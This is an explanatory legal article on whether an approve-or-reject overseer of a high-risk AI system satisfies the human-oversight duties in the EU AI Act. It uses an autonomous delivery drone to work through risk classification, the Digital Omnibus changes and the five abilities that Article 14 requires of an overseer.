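# Human oversight of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act, and whether an overseer can merely approve

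## What is the AI Act's human overseer, and what is an approval-only role?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It classifies AI systems by risk and requires human oversight of those it classes as high-risk. Whoever builds such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and whoever uses it must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. The Act does not specify how much real choice those people must have. Some systems let the overseer only accept or refuse a single proposal, and it is unsettled whether that meets the Act's requirement.

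The overseer of an autonomous delivery drone can end up in an approval-only role. An operator loads a parcel and enters a destination. The drone takes off, finds its own route, drops the parcel and flies home, and the operator follows it over the mobile phone network once it is out of sight. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of who must prove what when an AI system causes damage, uses this type of drone as one of its cases. Suppose that on one flight the battery runs low or the wind becomes strong, and the drone hands the decision to a person at a screen. The screen lists six actions, such as landing or flying higher, but a second AI system has greyed out five of them as unsafe. The person has seven seconds to select the sixth or reject it. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) built a screen of this kind for an online experiment with simulated flights.

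The person at that screen has an approval-only role, meaning they can accept or refuse the one action the system offers but cannot choose another. A caseworker who could confirm or reject a computer's decision on a benefit claim but not amend it would also have an approval-only role.

How useful the power to refuse is depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the overseer refuses or does nothing. If a drone lands on the nearest clear ground when its overseer presses "reject", the overseer can always replace a bad proposal with a safe landing. If the drone instead keeps flying on a dying battery, the button is nearly useless. This second kind of option is usually called a pseudo-choice, a formal choice in which no alternative can prevent the harm.

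### The Act in outline

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems come next and carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. For limited-risk systems, the main concern is transparency (a chatbot's users should know that they are talking to a machine). The Act mostly does not regulate the many remaining systems.

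Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and identifying people remotely by their faces. The second is through product safety law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and the product falls under an EU law listed in Annex I that requires an outside body to assess it before sale. A safety component is, roughly, a part meant to prevent or reduce danger, or one whose failure would endanger people or property. The AI in a surgical robot is a standard example.

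The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices and lifts. For products in Section B, the requirements apply only through the law of the relevant sector. Aviation law is in Section B, so it is harder to determine how the requirements apply to a delivery drone than to a surgical robot.

Three parties matter for oversight. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. The overseer is the natural person (the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company) whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. In the drone case, the provider might be the manufacturer, the deployer a parcel company, and the overseer one of the parcel company's employees. A firm that builds drones and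 flies them itself is both provider and deployer. A second AI system that monitors the first may be a sensible precaution, but it cannot be the overseer because it is not a natural person.

Most of the provider's duties are in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. They cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 14 covers oversight, and Article 26 contains the matching duties of deployers. The stated aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" despite the other requirements.

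That last phrase means the overseer is there to catch dangers that the other safeguards miss. Good data, testing and documentation are supposed to deal with most dangers before the drone leaves the ground, so the overseer matters most when these have fallen short. This is a problem for an approval-only role. If the software has misread the situation and the screen offers only one action, the overseer can only approve it or accept the default outcome.

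### Where the oversight duty came from

The idea of human oversight predates the Act. An independent expert group set up by the Commission published ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The first of their seven requirements for trustworthy AI was "human agency and oversight". According to *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a summary on the Austrian research portal era.gv.at, the experts thought developers could achieve proper oversight through "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-in-command approaches". Human-in-command broadly means that people keep control over whether and when to use the system.

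The guidelines were not binding, but in 2021 the Commission proposed a binding regulation whose requirements included human oversight of high-risk systems. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, settled its position in December 2022, and the European Parliament followed in June 2023. The two reached an informal deal in December 2023 and signed the Act on 13 June 2024, according to the legislative history on europeansources.info. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha points out in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

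The experts' guidelines named three arrangements of people and machines, but Article 14 names none of them. It lists things the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", such as understanding the system's limits, disregarding its output and stopping it. A provider therefore cannot comply just by pointing to a person somewhere in the process. Article 14 also has no list of forbidden roles, so an approval-only role has to be checked against each ability.

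### When the duties start to apply

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Under the original timetable they would have started on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026 that entered into force on 27 July, moved both dates:

| Route to high-risk status | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
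|---|---|---|
| Annex III (sensitive uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025), still listed the new dates when its research service last updated it on 21 October 2026.

The legislators gave their reasons in the preamble to the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Technical standards were late, as were the national bodies meant to supervise and assess high-risk systems, and these delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. The standards matter because a provider's system is presumed to comply if it follows an official harmonised standard. According to the European Parliament timeline, the two European standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard,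 on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A drone maker therefore has no harmonised standard on oversight to consult about whether one permitted action and a reject button are enough.

Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. That seems a fair description of the changes to human oversight, since the Omnibus delayed the application of Article 14 but left its wording as it was.

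The Omnibus made two other changes that could narrow Article 14's reach. For Section A products, the Commission can now limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where the product's own safety law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The Omnibus also changed the rule for high-risk systems already on the market or in service when the duties begin. These systems now come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private parcel company could in principle keep using an older system with an approval-only screen as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

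A lighter duty is already in force. Article 4 requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support the "AI literacy" of the staff who operate it, meaning roughly their ability to use it in an informed way. The Omnibus also softened this duty, and the article now states that no one has to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

### In the loop, on the loop

Much of the debate about oversight uses two phrases that do not appear in Article 14. A human in the loop is a person who must contribute before the system's output can take effect. A human on the loop is a person who can stop or change an output that would otherwise take effect. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the first to a gate and the second to a switch.

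The phrase "human in the loop" has meant several things, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human is there to prevent accidents. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is there to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human's responses are used for further training. Someone who labels photographs for a training set and an officer who authorises a strike are both "in the loop", but one legal test is unlikely to suit both equally.

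The drone's overseer could be either a gate or a switch, and you couldn't tell which from the screen alone. If the drone hovers until the overseer approves the proposed landing, the overseer is a gate, and so in the loop. If the drone lands after seven seconds unless the overseer presses "reject", the overseer is a switch. Baum and Laux find the same distinction in an older and influential scale of automation, where a computer that acts "if the human approves" sits one step below a computer that allows a limited time for a veto. That step looks like a small increase in automation, but it means that a distracted overseer who does nothing permits the landing instead of blocking it.

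Neither position guarantees that the overseer is paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, and Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this tendency in themselves. An approval-only screen leaves overseers prone to it because the system has already selected an option, time is short, and there is no second option to compare with the first. Baum and Laux hold that a person who has to click "approve" for every decision, but does so without genuine judgment, is not an overseer.

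### Two questions about the approval-only role

The legal question is whether Articles 14 and 26 allow an overseer who can only accept or refuse. The practical question is whether such an overseer can prevent or minimise the risks that oversight is meant to address. The answers might differ, since a provider might formally satisfy every item in Article 14 with a screen that never prevents a crash. But the law requires *effective* oversight, so evidence about what overseers can do in practice is also relevant to the legal question.

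In *Don't blame me*, a second report on the drone experiment, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) write that limiting people to approving or ignoring a recommendation may suit only some settings but "might align with emerging regulatory requirements", and they give the AI Act as an example. A paragraph later, they agree with Sarah Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act. The two statements are compatible only if some approval-only roles offer more than a pseudo-choice. Whether the drone overseer's role does depends first on what happens after the overseer presses "reject".

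## Is an autonomous drone a high-risk AI system?

Some autonomous drones are high-risk under Article 6 and Annex I of the AI Act, but that alone does not make Article 14 on human oversight apply to them. Unmanned aircraft are in Section B of Annex I, so oversight requirements for an ordinary delivery drone have to come through aviation law. Article 14 does apply in full to some drones, but usually because of the job they do, such as identifying people for the police.

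The Act also classifies AI systems rather than aircraft, and one drone can carry several AI systems. The delivery drone with the seven-second screen has at least two, one that flies it and one that greys out options as unsafe. A third might plan the order of deliveries. These systems can fall into different classes.

The most detailed guidance on classification is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May 2026. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also predates the Digital Omnibus. It already gives the postponed dates, but it quotes the old definition of a safety component and an old list of the articles that apply to Section B products. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*,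 a law firm's overview, reports no formal timetable for adoption, while the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

Article 6(1), the product safety route, sets two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by an Annex I law, or its provider must intend it as a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product (a third-party conformity assessment).

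The AI on a drone will nearly always be a component, so whether it is high-risk depends largely on the definition of a safety component in Article 3(14). The European Union amended that definition in the Omnibus because the old wording risked making too many systems high-risk, and added related rules to Article 6.

| | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | A component that fulfils a safety function, which the Act did not define | A component meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property |
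| Dangerous failure | A component whose failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property | Unchanged |
| Exclusion | None | AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety |

A component needs to meet only one of the first two rows. The exception at the end of the exclusion row, the new Article 6(1b), covers any software whose failure could bring the aircraft down on someone, however the provider describes its purpose. A drone maker therefore can't use the exclusion for navigation software by describing it as a tool for automating deliveries. Article 6(1b) mentions health and safety but not property, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers convenience software that could only ever damage property.

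The European Commission had reasoned similarly in its draft, and two of its farming examples apply to drones. AI that decides where to spray chemicals can be a safety component even if its maker only wanted to save chemicals, because it might spray people standing nearby. AI on a drone that forecasts crop yields or plans irrigation is not a safety component if its failure could not endanger anyone. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss or inconvenience does not count. Software that could misjudge a landing site would therefore probably qualify, but not software that could only send a parcel to the wrong town.

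The AI that greys out options on the overseer's screen, leaving only one action, is even more clearly a safety component. Its purpose is to keep the overseer from choosing something dangerous, which is a safety function under the new definition.

The second condition is harder to apply, since many product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The Commission considers that these products still meet the condition, because legislators chose to put them under closer scrutiny. The manufacturer's choice of procedure does not change the class of the AI. The Omnibus fits this reading. It expressly lets makers of Section A products containing high-risk AI keep the self-assessment option, provided they also follow standards covering the Act's requirements. This provision would be pointless if self-assessment took a product out of the high-risk class.

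EU drone rules sort flights by risk, and the amount of outside checking varies accordingly. For the riskiest flights, an aviation authority certifies the drone's design. Aviation law uses different terms, but certification should count as third-party assessment because an independent authority examines the product before use. Small drones for the low-risk "open" category are sold under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), which works more like ordinary product law. Whether their AI meets the second condition depends on the procedure that applies to the drone's class. For flights between these two levels of risk, an authority approves the operation, sometimes without any outside assessment of the aircraft, so the AI on those drones may not be high-risk under Article 6(1).

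### Why Article 14 does not apply directly

Section B lists Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's main civil aviation law, as far as it concerns the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and the equipment that controls them remotely. Article 2(2) of the AI Act limits which of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the current list is Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, apply only once the sector's own law has incorporated the Act's high-risk requirements.

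Articles 14 and 26 are not on the list, so the AI that flies a delivery drone can be high-risk without Article 14 obliging its provider to design it for human oversight or Article 26 obliging the parcel company to appoint an overseer. Read literally, Article 2(2) also exempts this kind of AI from the AI literacy duty in Article 4. That result is unlikely to have been intended, because a farm business would then have to support the AI literacy of staff who use a drone's crop-forecasting software but not of staff who supervise its high-risk flight software.

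The requirements are meant to reach drones through Article 108, which amends the aviation regulation. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Article 14. The Commission would adapt Article 14's requirements to aviation and write them into an aviation rule, which would then bind the drone's maker. The original Article 108 covered the Commission's powers over unmanned aircraft, among others, and the Omnibus added the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. The instruction has applied since 27 July 2026, well before any of the high-risk duties apply.

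Article 14 only has to be "taken into account", so the Commission must consider it but does not have to copy it. The Commission could conclude that a well-designed approve-or-reject screen is enough for some flights. Under the preamble to the Omnibus, Section B laws are expected to incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15 "in due course", but the Commission is also to respect the specific features of aviation and not interfere with the sector's existing authorities. The preamble sets no date for aviation.

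The European Union could have been firmer about drones, as it was about machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines. In exchange, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act and give a consistent level of protection. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Drones have no equivalent guarantee, although EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is working on rules for AI.

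Article 108 also covers only the design requirements for oversight in Chapter III, Section 2, not the deployer's duty in Section 3 to appoint a competent overseer with the necessary authority. The Commission could therefore comply fully with Article 108 by adopting a rule on screens and stop buttons that sets no requirements for the person using them. Those requirements would have to come from aviation law's rules on remote pilots.

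Article 108 is broader than Article 6(1) in one respect, because it refers to AI systems that are safety components and does not mention third-party assessment. Future aviation rules based on Article 108 could therefore cover the AI on a drone that has had no third-party assessment, even if that AI is not high-risk.

Under the new Article 60a, member states may allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products to see whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. A country must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. A drone maker in that country could then test an oversight screen against Article 14 before any aviation rule required it.

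### Could another product law bring Article 14 back in?

A drone is an aircraft, but it also contains a radio and may carry machinery, and a small one may be a toy. If a Section A law covers it, Article 14 might apply directly after all.

Radio law is very unlikely to make a drone's AI high-risk. Most consumer drones are also radio equipment, and the Radio Equipment Directive is in Section A. But as the European Commission notes in its draft, that directive lets manufacturers assess the safety of their own products without an outside body, even if they don't follow harmonised standards. A radio product may need outside assessment for other reasons, such as its use of the radio spectrum, but under the new Article 6(1c), an assessment required solely because of risks other than those to health and safety no longer meets the second condition.

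Toys are a more realistic possibility. The preamble to the Toy Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509, confirms that AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a toy that requires third-party assessment. A drone designed for children to play with could contain such a component, for example software that stops the propellers when a hand comes near.

But a toy drone is also an unmanned aircraft, so it may fall under both sections of Annex I. Article 2(2) has no rule for that overlap. One could argue that being in Section B excludes Article 14, or that being in Section A makes it apply. The Omnibus added a rule on which assessment procedure to follow when a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, but none for Sections A and B. A toy maker would be safer assuming that Article 14 applies. In most homes, its design duty would then apply without the deployer duties in Article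 26, because someone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer.

Machinery law matters mainly for equipment attached to a drone, such as a crop sprayer or a winch that lowers parcels. Before the Omnibus, AI in such equipment might have come under Article 14 directly. Now that machinery is in Section B, any oversight requirement will come from the rules the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation.

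### Drones that are high-risk because of their use

Under the second route, Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if its intended purpose is one of the uses in Annex III, and Articles 14 and 26 then apply in full. Systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if a human is put in the loop.

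The provider defines the intended purpose, but the European Commission would limit the provider's ability to avoid high-risk classification by describing that purpose vaguely. If a company markets drone software for all kinds of surveillance and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the software's intended purpose will include them. Forbidding police use in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales brochure shows police officers using the product. A customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

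Two identical drones could be in different classes if their makers sold them for different purposes. Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum or border control. A drone that spots people in small boats could be doing this or searching for survivors. The European Commission's draft leaves systems intended exclusively for search and rescue out of the border control category, but includes systems intended for both purposes.

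The question is harder when a drone's AI is high-risk by both routes. If a single system flies the drone and identifies people at a border, it is high-risk under Article 6(1) as part of an aircraft and under Article 6(2) because of its use. The better reading is that Article 2(2) limits only the consequences of Article 6(1), so Article 14 still applies through Article 6(2). Article 6(2) applies "in addition", and it would be strange if a company could escape the oversight duty by moving its cameras from a mast to a drone. But the wording leaves this unsettled, because Article 2(2) can also be read as removing Article 14 from the whole system, since it is a high-risk system related to a Section B product. Keeping the flight software separate from the surveillance software would make it easier to tell which rules apply to each, but the Commission intends to assess linked systems as one where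 they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

### Military and dual-use drones

The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far as" they are marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who operates the system. Reconnaissance drones that a private contractor runs solely for an army are therefore outside the Act, but drones that a military unit lends to the police for crowd surveillance may fall within it.

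Many drones are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. The Act's military exemption covers them only when they are "exclusively" for military purposes. If a manufacturer sells one model to both an army and parcel companies, the army's purchases do not exempt the civilian version. But if an army buys an ordinary delivery drone and uses it only to supply troops, that use falls outside the Act.

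The European Commission's draft discusses a similar case, a system intended for both police forces and intelligence services. The system counts as high-risk if the police use is in Annex III, but the intelligence service has no deployer duties. The provider would have to build in the means of oversight for both customers, but only the police would have to appoint someone to use them.

### Four drones

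The table gives the result for four typical drones. "Directly" means under the AI Act itself and not through a future aviation rule.

| Drone | Is its AI high-risk? | Does Article 14 apply directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Small camera drone | Possibly, through Section B | No, unless the drone is also a toy |
| Certified delivery drone | Yes, through Section B | No |
| Police surveillance drone | Depends on what the AI does with people | Yes for facial recognition, emotion recognition or profiling; no for spotting objects or movements |
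| Drone guarding a power grid | Probably, through Annex III, if the grid company is a designated critical entity | Yes, for the guarding AI |

A small camera drone follows a cyclist, films the ride and steers around trees. The software that frames the shot is a convenience, since its failure would only spoil the film. The software that avoids trees is a safety component because it also keeps the drone from hitting people. Whether the drone meets the second condition of Article 6(1) depends on the assessment procedure for its class, but Article 14 does not apply directly in either case. If the drone meets the condition, its AI is high-risk but falls under Section B. If it does not, the AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1). A wedding photographer who flies the drone for money is a deployer, but has no Article 26 duties for the flight software either.

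A certified delivery drone meets both conditions, because its navigation software could injure people if it failed and an aviation authority has certified the aircraft. The drone's AI is therefore high-risk, but its maker will have to provide for human oversight only to the extent that aviation law requires it. So if the parcel company's overseer has a screen that only lets them accept or reject one proposed landing, nobody can challenge that screen as a direct breach of Article 14. A challenger could argue instead that the Commission should rule out such screens when it writes aviation rules on AI, or that existing aviation law already rules them out.

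The flight software of a **police surveillance drone** is again a matter for aviation law, and partly for national law, because the EU's aviation regulation generally does not cover aircraft while they are doing police work. The surveillance software is instead a matter for the AI Act, but watching a crowd from the air is not among the five law enforcement uses listed in Annex III: assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, using polygraphs and similar tools, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that someone will offend, and profiling people during criminal investigations.

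In the European Commission's draft, AI that reads number plates, finds weapons or detects unusual movements would not generally be high-risk. A drone that reports a person in a fighting stance would therefore usually not be high-risk, but one that infers anger from the person's face would be, because Annex III lists emotion recognition separately. The difference is small, since an officer might respond to both alerts in the same way.

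Facial recognition from a distance is also high-risk, and the Act mostly bans the police from using it live in public places. The exceptions are searching for missing people and certain victims, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. National law must allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally authorise it beforehand. In urgent cases the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. A police drone used under these conditions still needs human oversight under Article 14.

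**A drone guarding a power grid.** Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, including the electricity supply. One example in the draft guidelines is AI for protecting the perimeter of electricity infrastructure, "such as camera systems, radar systems and drone control systems". This is the draft's most direct statement about drones under Annex III, but "drone control systems" could mean systems that steer guard drones or systems that detect and stop hostile ones.

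The Commission adds that the AI is high-risk under this entry only if a member state has formally identified the electricity company using it as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. Providers may not know which customers have been identified, because the designation can be confidential. The Commission suggests that providers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that critical entities can require compliance in their contracts.

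Other passages in the draft make the result less certain. One excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and guarding a perimeter mostly means keeping third parties out. In another, the Commission considers robots that patrol heating plants not high-risk because they can only detect problems and cannot intervene. A drone that only sends pictures of a fence to a control room is much like those robots, but one that automatically triggers a protective shutdown when it finds an intruder is more likely to count as a safety component. The Commission would also exclude safety components used in nuclear energy production, though a nuclear plant's electrical equipment could still be covered.

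The final guidelines may have to be broader on critical infrastructure, because the draft counts only components with a direct protective function, while the new Article 6(1b) includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Under either test, a drone that actively protects a designated company's substation is probably high-risk. Article 14 would then apply directly to the screen used by the drone's overseer but not to the parcel company's, even if both screens offered the same single option.

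## What must an overseer be able to do under Articles 14 and 26?

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, the overseer of a high-risk AI system must be able to understand and monitor it, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, set that output aside, and intervene or stop the system. The provider and the deployer are responsible for making this possible, and the overseer has no personal duty under Article 14 or Article 26.

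Article 14 can apply to the delivery drone only through future aviation rules, but these five abilities are a reasonable guide to what those rules might require of its seven-second screen.

### Effective oversight during use

Article 14(1) requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that natural persons can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The design must include "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so the provider is responsible for the overseer's interface as well as the software behind it.

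The Act does not define "effectively". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat effectiveness as the standard for judging compliance, so someone has to check whether an oversight measure works, not just whether it exists.

Oversight takes place during use, but the provider has to prepare for it much earlier. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025), a study of the near-final text, points out that most of the measures are technical or organisational and so belong at the design stage. The overseer might also have to do some work before the system is used. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to a system is not effective enough on its own, Article 14 also obliges providers to design for oversight in advance. For example, a drone's overseer could mark acceptable emergency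 landing sites on a map before take-off, when they have more time to think.

Article 14(2) requires oversight to address risks from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a drone maker can foresee that parcel companies will fly in stronger winds than the manual allows, it has to design oversight for those flights too. Griesel and Matschak report that the European Parliament wanted oversight to protect the environment as well as health, safety and fundamental rights, but the final text leaves out the environment. Article 14 therefore doesn't require an overseer to be able to stop a drone from disturbing nesting birds.

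Having an overseer does not justify weakening the other safeguards, according to Melanie Fink, who wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act. In a podcast episode that Universiteit Leiden (2026) summarised, she argued that the human should not be the only safeguard against a disastrous decision.

### Who supplies the oversight measures

Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. For example, a drone over a crowded street needs closer oversight than the same drone over farmland. Griesel and Matschak expect the demands to be high in general, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. In a checklist on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, also advises more formal and fail-safe oversight where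 the risk to people is high.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A stop control on the drone's screen is a built-in measure. A limit on how many drones one person may watch at a time is a measure for the deployer.

In both cases the provider decides what the measures are, so its mistakes limit what the deployer can do. If the drone maker builds a screen with one available action, the parcel company can't give its staff a second one, however well it trains them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a compliance checklist for hiring software. One item is whether the provider and deployer have an ongoing feedback mechanism to refine the measures as new risks emerge. Such a mechanism would help if overseers kept finding seven seconds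 too short, because only the drone maker can change the limit, and it has to hear about the problem first.

### How firm are the five abilities?

Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", but the Act doesn't explain either term. Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, suggests in *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) that a measure is appropriate if it suits the kind of system and its task, and proportionate if its intensity fits the risk and the system's autonomy. A low-risk system might need only periodic checks, while a very autonomous one might need constant monitoring.

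Wojdyło warns providers against using "appropriate" as an excuse to leave out an ability. He would rather they change the system to fit the Act, even if it then works more slowly. His reading makes sense for a safety law, but the wording still lets a provider argue that some ability is inappropriate for its product.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the list assumes people can follow what a system is doing in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically possible. The paper is about AI agents, but both assumptions are also questionable for a drone in the air.

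### Understanding and monitoring the system

The overseer must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor its operation, including by detecting and addressing anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. According to Griesel and Matschak, the Commission first proposed full understanding, but Parliament wanted only sufficient understanding because full understanding is hardly feasible for autonomous systems. The final wording is closer to Parliament's.

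A drone's overseer therefore needs to know the drone's practical weaknesses, such as a tendency to mistake wet tarmac for water or overestimate its battery in cold weather, but not how a neural network recognises a lawn. They also need information about the flight in progress. One question in the recruitment checklist is what information the overseer receives "in each individual case". For a drone, that would include its position and remaining charge, the wind, and a camera picture.

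The seven-second screen cannot provide all of this, because it appears only when the drone hands over a decision. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which gives practical advice and no legal interpretation, the EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. They often fail to detect when a situation exceeds their abilities. A drone that mistakes a playground for an empty field may not hand over the decision. The overseer therefore needs a live view throughout the flight and a way to intervene without waiting for the drone to hand over a decision.

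### Staying aware of automation bias

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as the drone's screen does. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly.

A provider could try to comply by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this and argue that Article 14 should instead require measures that make over-reliance less likely. The article gives them some support because it requires effective oversight, but its provision on automation bias mentions only awareness. They admit that a lack of awareness would be hard to prove. One decision rarely shows bias, so a court would probably need an expert to examine the overseer's working conditions.

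Some of the countermeasures they cite, including on-screen reminders, a slower pace and a record of past decisions, come from efforts to reduce racial and gender bias in courts, especially in the United States. A reminder on the drone's screen would use up part of the seven seconds, and a slower pace is possible only if the drone can wait safely. Keeping a record is easier. If the logs show that an overseer approved hundreds of landings within a second of seeing each one, the company has good reason to suspect that the overseer is no longer checking.

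Overseers can also trust a system too little. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that by naming only over-reliance, legislators may have chosen to tolerate some human error to keep people in charge. Such an error could be serious when a drone's battery is nearly empty, because an overseer who rejects a safe landing might cause the crash that oversight should prevent.

### Interpreting the output

The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. On the drone's screen, the output is five grey options and one active one. Grey could mean that an action would certainly cause a crash, that it is slightly riskier than the active option, or that the software could not assess it. The active option could be safe or merely the least dangerous of six bad ones. The overseer must be able to tell these cases apart to interpret the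 screen correctly.

The EDPS recommends that systems show confidence scores and clearly explain their output. For the drone, the system could show a few words beside each option, such as "gusts too strong above 60 metres", and estimate how likely the proposed landing is to succeed. More detail would not necessarily help, because nobody can read a long explanation in seven seconds.

Article 14 leaves the form of explanation open. Griesel and Matschak think an explanation that only a machine can read would probably not be enough. They find it unclear whether the interpretation tools must be state of the art.

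### Disregarding, overriding or reversing the output

The overseer must be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use" the system or "to otherwise disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act doesn't define these verbs. In ordinary language, an overseer disregards an output by not acting on it, overrides it by substituting another decision, and reverses it by undoing it. How much choice this gives the overseer depends partly on whether "or" lets a provider support only one of these actions.

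Before take-off, an overseer who decides not to use the system can simply cancel the flight. In the air, they can stop using the flight software only if something else can fly the drone, such as manual controls or a simpler autopilot. The interface would then need a control for switching to it, separate from the approve and reject buttons.

Wojdyło treats reversing an output and deciding not to use the system as two ways of avoiding the same harm. If they were separate requirements, he argues, the Act would in effect ban high-risk systems with irreversible outputs, including some used in critical infrastructure and medicine. If nobody can reverse an output, the overseer must be able to decide against using the system before the output takes effect.

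His example is an AI system that watches thousands of students during an exam and removes those it catches cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so a person should review each removal before it happens, with enough time to examine it. A drone that lands on a busy road can also cause irreversible harm. On Wojdyło's reading, the overseer must be able to assess each emergency landing before the drone commits to it, and the provider would have to show that seven seconds is long enough.

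### Intervening and stopping in a safe state

The overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Critics of the original proposal had objected that stopping a system can be dangerous. Griesel and Matschak give the example that switching off AI that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery could be fatal. Parliament wanted an exception for cases where human interference would increase the risk or harm performance, but the final text does not include it.

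A stop button that cut a drone's motors in flight would not meet this requirement. Depending on the situation, the safe state might be hovering, landing under control or flying home. Hovering is safe in calm air with plenty of charge, but not with two per cent of the battery left. The drone maker therefore has to work out which state is safe at each stage of a flight, or let the overseer choose.

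The reject button could also serve as the stop button only if the default outcome is a safe state. Otherwise the screen needs another control.

### Responsiveness to the operator

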